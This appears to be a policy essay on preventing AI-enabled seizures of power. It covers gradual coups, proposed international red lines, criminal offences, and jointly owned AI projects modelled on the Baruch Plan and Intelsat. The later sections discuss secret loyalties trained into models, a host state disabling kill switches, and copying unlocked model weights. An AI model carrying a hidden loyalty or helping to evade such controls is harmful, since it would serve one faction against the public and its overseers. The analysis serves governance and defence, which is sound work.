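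The African Union treated a gradual coup in Guinea differently from a sudden one. In 2020 President Alpha Condé held a referendum on a new constitution, then used it to run for a third term, which the old constitution had forbidden. The African Union did not suspend Guinea, although its charter covers constitutional changes that infringe on democratic changes of government. When soldiers overthrew Condé in September 2021, the African Union suspended the country within a week.

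Gradual capture is harder for other governments to condemn than a sudden coup, which has a clear date and culprit and usually a deposed president who asks for help. It happens through a series of laws and appointments, each with a plausible defence. The leader responsible still controls the country's diplomats, who can argue its case and trade favours for votes. Many of the presidents who have to judge that leader may also want a third term themselves, and so be reluctant to condemn the leader.

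Venezuela shows how long this can take. Hugo Chávez won his first presidential election in 1998, but the supreme court did not try to take over the legislature's powers until 2017. In June 2018, 19 members of the Organization of American States voted for a resolution that declared an unconstitutional alteration and opened the way to suspending Venezuela. Suspension would have needed 24 votes, and Venezuela had already announced that it was leaving.

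The rules can work against an elected president who tries to seize power too quickly. In May 1993 President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala dissolved the congress and the supreme court. The OAS condemned him, the United States threatened his country's trade privileges, the constitutional court ruled against him, and the army withdrew its support. He lost office in about a week. But a quick seizure of power does not always bring a response. The African Union did not suspend Tunisia after President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021 and began ruling by decree.

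An AI-enabled coup could easily happen gradually. A president might replace tax inspectors with AI one year, prosecutors the next and riot police the year after, defending each step as a way to save money. No single step would look like a coup, and the officials most likely to object would already have lost their jobs.

Governments could make gradual seizures of power easier to recognise by agreeing to duties with deadlines. For example, each member could promise a yearly audit, by independent auditors from outside the country, of who can command its police and military AI, and a yearly vote in parliament on whether to keep using it. A president who cancelled the audit or skipped the vote would breach the agreement on a known date. A panel of judges from other member states could decide whether a breach had occurred, so that presidents did not have to judge one another. A ruler with a loyal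 parliament could still win the vote, but would find it harder to fake the audit.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 a group of scientists, former politicians and campaigners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, meaning absolute prohibitions, by the end of 2026, and called for "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and the Chinese company Z.ai.

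The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but three of its examples match Amodei's concerns: mass surveillance, weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, and AI that manipulates large populations with superhuman persuasion. It notes that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted a ban on using AI for mass surveillance. That ban is only a recommendation, and China is one of the 193, so its adoption is better evidence that governments will agree to such a ban than that they will follow it.

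The campaign argues that red lines are feasible because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. An engineered virus would cross borders, but a president who escapes the control of the courts may at first harm only their own country. Governments looking for the least they can all agree on would therefore probably leave out seizures of power.

The organisers continued the campaign over the next year, partly through a meeting of more than 140 people in London in December 2025, described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The September 2026 call published by the President of Finland partly met their request by raising the idea of a new international institution, but it did not mention surveillance, propaganda or seizures of power. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates all supported the call, and would have had more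 reason to object if it had mentioned these subjects.

The organisers' own priorities have also changed. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, gives first priority to limiting recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). It asks governments to set a common, independently verified threshold and to open negotiations immediately. The statement still lists large-scale manipulation and human rights violations among the dangers, but none of its main requests addresses them directly.

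A limit on self-improvement could still help prevent a seizure of power, because outside checks on automated research would make it harder to pass a secret loyalty from one model to the next. The statement also says that auditors should choose what to test and that safety rules should cover models a company uses only internally.

By early December 2026 governments had not begun to negotiate binding red lines, so the deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes Guterres's one-year timetable for an AI risk framework, which in effect sets a later deadline. The organisers could ask that the framework include a ban on AI-enabled seizures of power.

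### Who would face prosecution

Critics can reasonably expect powerful governments to use a new criminal law against their enemies and ignore their own violations. OMFIF's *Taking a stand* (2026) presents the taboo and strict limits on technology sales to foreign powers as Amodei's answer to abuse by those powers. *Current Affairs*' "AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination" argues that rivalry between great powers is itself the danger and that only international cooperation can make AI safe.

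China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang shows how uneven enforcement can be. Police there used a computer system to flag people for investigation, and the authorities detained very many people. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might be crimes against humanity. The ICC's prosecutor had already declined to investigate because China is not a member, and the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the findings. The United States also protects itself and its allies, and has sanctioned ICC judges and prosecutors.

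Amodei's best reply is that his proposals start with democracies restraining themselves before they ask anything of others. He also names democratic governments and AI companies among the possible threats. That answer will convince few people abroad until a democracy passes such a law and applies it to its own officials. Amnesty International USA and other groups have said that anyone who chooses to deploy AI that is used to commit international crimes should face prosecution, with no exception for democracies.

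Enforcement can also improve after a ruler loses power. Police in the Philippines arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague to face charges over killings in his campaign against drugs. He had withdrawn the country from the ICC while in office, but the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed before the withdrawal took effect. Prosecution after a change of government is a weak deterrent for rulers who expect AI to keep them in power for life. It may do more to deter their generals and engineers, who cannot be sure the ruler will stay in power.

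Guinea is also a warning. The court sentenced the junta leader to 20 years in prison for the stadium massacre, but another coup leader pardoned him in March 2025.

### Whether the rules would violate sovereignty

The United States and China would both resist an international ban, for the same reasons they have their own AI programmes. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Both governments could argue that a country's own courts and voters should deal with a leader who breaks its constitution.

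This argument is good as long as those courts and voters can still act. It fails once the leader has disabled them, because nobody inside the country can then enforce the constitution, and the leader is claiming sovereignty that they took from the public. African governments accepted this reasoning when they agreed to suspend one another after coups, even though many of them had fought colonial rule and placed a high value on non-interference.

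An international ban also need not authorise invasion. The Rome Statute's preamble states that the treaty does not authorise any member to intervene in another country's internal affairs. Governments could limit themselves to refusing recognition, stopping AI exports and prosecuting suspects who travel abroad. Because these steps concern governments' own diplomacy, trade and territory, they are less open to complaints about sovereignty.

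### How to define the offence

"Mass propaganda" could describe a dictator's chatbots, a vaccination campaign or an ordinary election advertisement. Vague wording would be especially dangerous here because a ruler could use the new crime to prosecute the opposition for using AI.

The EU's AI Act shows that lawmakers can write a narrower rule. It bans AI that uses deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. But a ruler could argue that contented, loyal citizens have suffered no significant harm, a difficulty that also arises under Article 7.

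A criminal offence could avoid the problem by naming acts that only people with control over AI can commit:

- using armed autonomous systems to stop a legislature, court or election authority from doing its work
- hiding a loyalty to a person or group in AI that a government or army uses
- removing the legal limits built into police or military AI in order to stay in office after a term ends

A president who surrounded parliament with drones would be guilty of the first offence even if nobody was hurt. An executive who tampered with a military model would be guilty of the second before any coup began, although someone would have to discover the tampering. Neither offence would cover an opposition party that used AI to write its leaflets.

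The list would not cover a popular president who used AI advice to win every vote and appoint every judge lawfully. Extending a criminal offence to cover that president would give prosecutors too much power over ordinary politics. The broader standard belongs in the rules on suspension because other governments can correct a mistaken suspension by restoring the country's seat, while a mistaken conviction could put an innocent politician in prison for years.

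## Proposals for a jointly owned AI project

Several states could build or own the most powerful AI together, so that none of them could use it alone. Advocates look to three precedents: a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international ownership, the European physics laboratory CERN, and Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite network. The most detailed AI proposal, from Forethought, would give the United States 52% of the votes and let its partners block a short list of major decisions.

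Joint ownership could make it harder for one state to dominate the others. But the country that hosts the data centres may be able to ignore the project's voting rules. An exclusive joint project would also replace several competing developers with one, which could concentrate power.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. That March, a group of American experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a UN body that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how this body would have spread its plants across countries so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

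Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June, made it tougher. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The plan called for an early survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was working.

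Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months, each would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

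Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the Baruch Plan. Any sequence of steps favoured one side, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet defences. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years and saw little reason to give up the bomb. Stalin had already committed himself to building one. He and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

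The dispute over the veto was mostly a distraction. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by declaring war.

A joint AI project that included China would face the problem of who goes first. Either China would have to open its data centres before it had any share in American models, or the United States would have to share its models before it knew what China was building. AI is also harder to own collectively than uranium, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

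### CERN and Intelsat

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results. These rules suit particle physics, which gives nobody much power over others. A frontier AI laboratory that published everything would give dangerous capabilities to any government or criminal group able to run its models. The United States would also be unlikely to fund most of a project in which New Zealand had an equal vote.

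Intelsat is a closer match because satellites, like AI, had both commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States set it up in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money in return for satellite service, a share of the profits and access to the technology. Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which members first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States therefore began with 60.1% of the votes. Its share fell as other countries joined, but could not drop below 50.5%.

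The American government still needed allies for 14 kinds of important decision, which required its own votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%. European governments could therefore delay a launch, but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States.

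These terms were temporary. American negotiators accepted a less favourable deal later in exchange for a quick start and control over the early choices. From 1973 a new agreement capped the American share of votes at 40%, however much the country used the system. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business.

The bargain worked because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make a similar bargain if it expects its lead in AI to grow. The United States might also accept one and later refuse to renegotiate, when its partners had little leverage left.

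### Two designs for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the stricter design, in which a consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Member states would order cloud computing companies to prevent large training runs elsewhere, and would deny advanced chips to countries that did not join. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a global cap on computing power, and argues that this would bring the most dangerous AI under "democratic oversight".

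That claim is hard to assess because Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rules. They would invite every country to join the ban on outside development but admit few people to the most sensitive research. Those few people and their host government would have enormous power unless a treaty specified who could overrule them.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is far more specific. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Forethought offers the proposal as a best guess and does not currently plan to continue most of this research, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

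| | MAGIC | Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to every country | Nine founders: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. Others, including China, may join later |
| Votes | No rules proposed | United States 52%, other founders 15% in total, 10% reserved for all countries in good standing, 23% for sale |
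| Training elsewhere | Banned above about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations | Needs the project's approval above 10²⁷ operations |
| Security | An isolated site in a neutral country such as Singapore, with vetted staff | Data centres in several founding countries, and an encrypted model divided among the founders |
| Benefits | Shared equitably among members | Profits in proportion to investment, with a share for non-members |

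Forethought's limit on training computation is a thousand times MAGIC's and leaves room for ordinary commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-4, already on sale when the MAGIC paper appeared, probably took about 20 times the computation that MAGIC would have allowed. Both limits would need to change as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

Forethought chose five of the project's founding countries because they already share intelligence with one another, and the other four because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan would not be a founder, because including it would make China less likely to take part, but it could join later.

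Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, whether to release it publicly and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Forethought says these values should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person, so a secret loyalty would break the project's rules.

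The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' condition. Without it, the United States could gain enough votes to make every major decision by itself. Companies may buy some of the 23% that is for sale, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote.

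Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) prefers fixed shares to one vote per person or per country. It argues that if votes followed population, a country could gain control by growing very fast, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Equal votes for each country would give people in small states far more influence than people in large ones. The paper admits that fixed shares could also become unfair as populations changed.

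### A vote among five countries

The exact shares can determine whether one country has a veto. Suppose five countries own a project together, votes match ownership shares, and important decisions need two-thirds of the votes. A country with 40% can block any of these decisions. If the agreement later caps its share at 30% and divides the remaining ten points equally among the other four, they will hold 70% and can together pass decisions without it.

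| Country | Votes at first | Votes after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 22.5% |
| C | 15% | 17.5% |
| D | 15% | 17.5% |
| E | 10% | 12.5% |

At first, A can block anything because the other four hold 60%, short of the 66.7% they need. To act, A needs the support of at least two partners.

After the cap, the other four hold 70% and can act without A only if they all agree. Without E, they would have 57.5%, which is not enough to act. A therefore needs one ally to block a decision, and it could offer E cheap computing power or military protection in exchange for its vote.

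Under a two-thirds rule, any country with more than a third of the votes has a veto. Intelsat's 40% cap would have left the United States with a veto, but the organisation's board could also act when all but three of its governors agreed, whatever their share of the votes.

A veto can prevent harm or prolong it. If members are deciding whether to give a new model to their armies, A's veto may stop a reckless plan. If the project is already running a model that seems secretly loyal to A's president, the same veto keeps the model running. The project's charter should therefore make it easier to suspend a model than to deploy one, for example by requiring two-thirds of the votes to deploy but only one-third to suspend. After the cap, B and E together could suspend a model over A's objections. They could misuse this power to extract concessions, so a suspension should lapse after a few weeks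 unless a majority renews it.

### What the host country controls

Now suppose that A hosts all the data centres. A's president loses a vote, sends soldiers to occupy the buildings and orders the engineers to keep working. The other members can expel A or impose sanctions, but A still has the chips and the model. Baruch warned of a similar danger in 1946. He thought a country that seized one of the international plants might produce a bomb within 12 months, but a country that seized a finished AI model could use it the same day.

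Forethought proposes several protections against the United States, the most likely host. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt each model's trained parameters and give every founder a part. Unlocking a model would take the agreement of six founders, so the United States could not do it with only four allies, and the other eight founders could do it without the United States.

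Encryption helps most while a model is in storage. Chips normally need a model's parameters in readable form to run it, so the host may be able to copy the model once the founders have unlocked it. Some chips can hide data from whoever operates them, but a government that controlled the building could take its time breaking their protections. It could also look for the kill switch and disconnect it before the seizure. A safer design would shut the machines down unless they kept receiving permission from several countries, although an ordinary network failure could then stop hospitals and power grids from using the model.

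Putting data centres in several countries may be the best protection against seizure by the host country. Oppenheimer's group hoped for similar protection when it proposed spreading out the atomic plants. If the other members could run the same model on their own machines, a host that seized its half would still have a rival of roughly equal strength. But every extra site creates another opportunity to steal the model, which is a reason to prefer MAGIC's isolated facility. Members would have to weigh the risk of theft by outsiders against the risk of seizure by one of their own.

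Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire one or more companies to build the models. A company's staff could train a secret loyalty into a model before any government had seen it. Voting rules would not reveal this, so experts from each member state would need to inspect the training data.

Joint ownership might help stop a leader from seizing power at home. Forethought argues in *AGI and World Government* that if one member government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. This is plausible as long as the leaders disagree, but they could also trade favours. For example, one country's president might back another's request for a surveillance system in return for a vote on armed drones, while the parliaments and courts of both countries had no say. Members could reduce this risk by requiring each government to get its parliament's approval before voting on a major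 decision.

### Sharing the profits

Under Forethought's plan, members could buy the most advanced chips and would receive profits in proportion to their investment. They would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries outside the project could also benefit if they stayed in "good standing" by not attacking a member or training very large models without permission. They would receive part of the profits, and could buy access to the project's models and trade in products developed with AI. A country that lost its good standing would lose all trade related to AI.

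The project would reserve 10% of its shares for countries in good standing. Half of these shares would be divided equally among the countries, and half in proportion to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion in a year, and 200 countries with a total of 8 billion people qualified, each country would get $250 million plus $6.25 per inhabitant. Barbados, with about 280,000 people, would get roughly $252 million, or $900 a person. Kenya, with about 57 million, would get around $600 million, or less than $11 a person. The United States would receive $520 billion from its own shares, in return for supplying just over half of the investment.

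These payments would be welcome but would give poorer countries little control. Members would decide who was in good standing, and the United States alone could block any such decision, so a government that criticised the United States would have reason to worry about its payments.

Other kinds of benefit are harder to take back. Hausenloy and colleagues expect their consortium's first results to be scientific, such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. A government that knows how to make a drug can keep making it after a dispute with the people who discovered it. Trained engineers and open-weight models are also hard to take back.

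### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Rival developers have the knowledge and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. They also have to sell their best models to stay in business, which gives everyone else access. A single project could keep its best models for itself. It would probably work more closely with the American government, and fewer outside experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty in its systems.

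Advocates of a single project reply that it would have no rival to race. *Taking control* expects that its proposed consortium could use the time gained to learn how to control advanced AI. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single leading project, accepts that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Forethought is less sure that merging projects would help, because governments can regulate a race between domestic companies and China might speed up its own project in response to a merged Western one.

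Better security is another argument for merging, since one organisation has fewer systems to defend. But a merged project would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it earlier and with greater effort than they would attack any one of several companies.

A jointly owned project could reduce the risk of concentrating power by training the underlying models and letting many companies adapt them and compete to sell them. Its charter could also ban it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought's researchers doubt that such limits would last. Companies share their models to avoid losing customers, but a project with no competitors would share its models only because a rule required it to, and it could drop that rule once it had enough power.

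The most persuasive reply is that healthy competition may not last. *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improves itself fast enough, whoever builds AGI first could gain enough of a lead to become, in effect, a world government. Its leader might be one company's chief executive or one country's president. A board of several governments would be much safer than either, especially if its members had agreed in advance to replace it with something more representative. The draft treaty would require lasting arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

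The value of a joint project depends largely on what it would replace. It would be better than a purely American government project, because other governments would see more of what was happening and have some means of stopping it. It would probably be worse than several independent developers under effective regulation. Forethought's 2026 proposal calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, but one of its main doubts is that such a project could concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

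As of December 2026, several companies in the United States and China build frontier models, so creating a monopoly now would remove existing competition. Allied governments could instead agree among themselves on the terms they would want, and propose them if the United States began to merge or nationalise its AI companies. Forethought also recommends working out a good design in advance, in case political opinion changes suddenly.

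### Why states might join

The United States would gain foreign money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also apply pressure, for example by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or build a rival project. Forethought concedes that many such threats look unrealistic today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all influence over it.

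President Trump's administration rejects even much weaker forms of global governance, so it is unlikely to let other governments decide when it may deploy a model. China has even less reason to join Forethought's project, because it would have to ask permission to train its largest models and could never outvote the United States. If China stayed out, the project would not have a monopoly, and cutting off AI trade would be unlikely to stop China, since it makes its own chips and models.

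### Europe's joint laboratory

Seven European countries have launched a smaller joint project, the European Future AI Lab (EFAI). The French president's office announced it on 2 December 2026 as a venture in "sovereign AI research" (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory that uses publicly funded computing time, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as more than €1 billion and the expected start of work as the second quarter of 2027.

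EFAI would add a developer instead of replacing the existing ones, so the main objection to a single project does not apply to it. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* proposes a European project of this kind and argues that a laboratory without commercial pressure to "release or perish" could try research that companies neglect. It also suggests bringing in partners from Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

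EFAI is unlikely to match the leading American companies soon because it has too little money. Forethought estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, roughly a thousand times EFAI's initial funding. The laboratory could still give European governments a fallback if they lost access to American models, and it could train experts to examine other developers' systems.

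If EFAI produces a powerful model, its members will need to know who may change or release it, and whether each can keep running it if the host country cuts off their access. They will find it easier to agree on these terms before work begins in 2027 than after one of them has a model on its territory that it would rather not share.
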